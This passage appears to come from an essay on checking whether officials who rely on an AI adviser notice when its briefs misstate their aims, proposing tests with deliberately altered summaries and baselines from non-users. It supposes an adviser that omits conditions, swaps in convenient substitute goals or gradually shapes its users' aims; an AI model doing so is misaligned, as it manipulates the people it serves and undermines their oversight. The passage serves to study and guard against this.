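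People may be worse than they expect at noticing whether a statement matches the view they gave earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave people a paper survey of moral statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden might now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

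Those participants had nothing at stake, and some had probably never thought about the issues before. A head of department who has defended a policy in public should do better. The result is still a reason to test whether principals notice when a brief misstates their aims.

A head of department may make only a dozen big decisions a year, far too few to measure a catch rate. The tester could instead use short summaries of the principal's aims. The principal first writes down these aims, including what they would give up for each. Some weeks later, they read 40 summaries, supposedly from the adviser, and mark any that are wrong. Half omit a condition, change a priority or replace what the principal cares about with a convenient substitute. The other half are accurate but use unfamiliar wording, to measure false rejections. Because the principal knows this is a test, the tester should also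 alter the stated aim in an occasional real brief and reveal the change before the principal acts on it.

Scoring is more complicated here than with savings figures, because a principal who accepts an altered aim may have changed their mind. The tester can show them both versions afterwards and ask which one they endorse. If they choose the altered one, they should be able to give a reason that wasn't in the brief, such as a conversation they have had with claimants since writing the original.

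The adviser may have influenced the original aim. The head may have chosen £1,000 after months of reading briefs that used similar figures. A perfect score on the test would then show that the head remembers the aim and can recognise departures from it, but not that the head would have chosen it without the adviser. Writing aims down before anyone uses the adviser avoids this problem for a while. Later, the office could ask people in similar jobs who don't use the adviser to set the figure independently, as a baseline. If they choose around £3,000 and people who use the adviser choose around £1,000, the adviser may have influenced its users.

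That influence may have been for the better. The first example of useful advice in the benefits office was a warning that missing paperwork is weak evidence of fraud, which would give a head of department good reason to change a policy. To find out whether a change of aim was an improvement, the principal has to hear the case against it from someone who doesn't depend on the adviser, such as a claimants' organisation, and then ask themselves whether they still endorse the new aim. This gets harder as more organisations use the same adviser. Once the claimants' organisation and every comparable office do, the principal may have nobody left to ask whose views it hasn't shaped.
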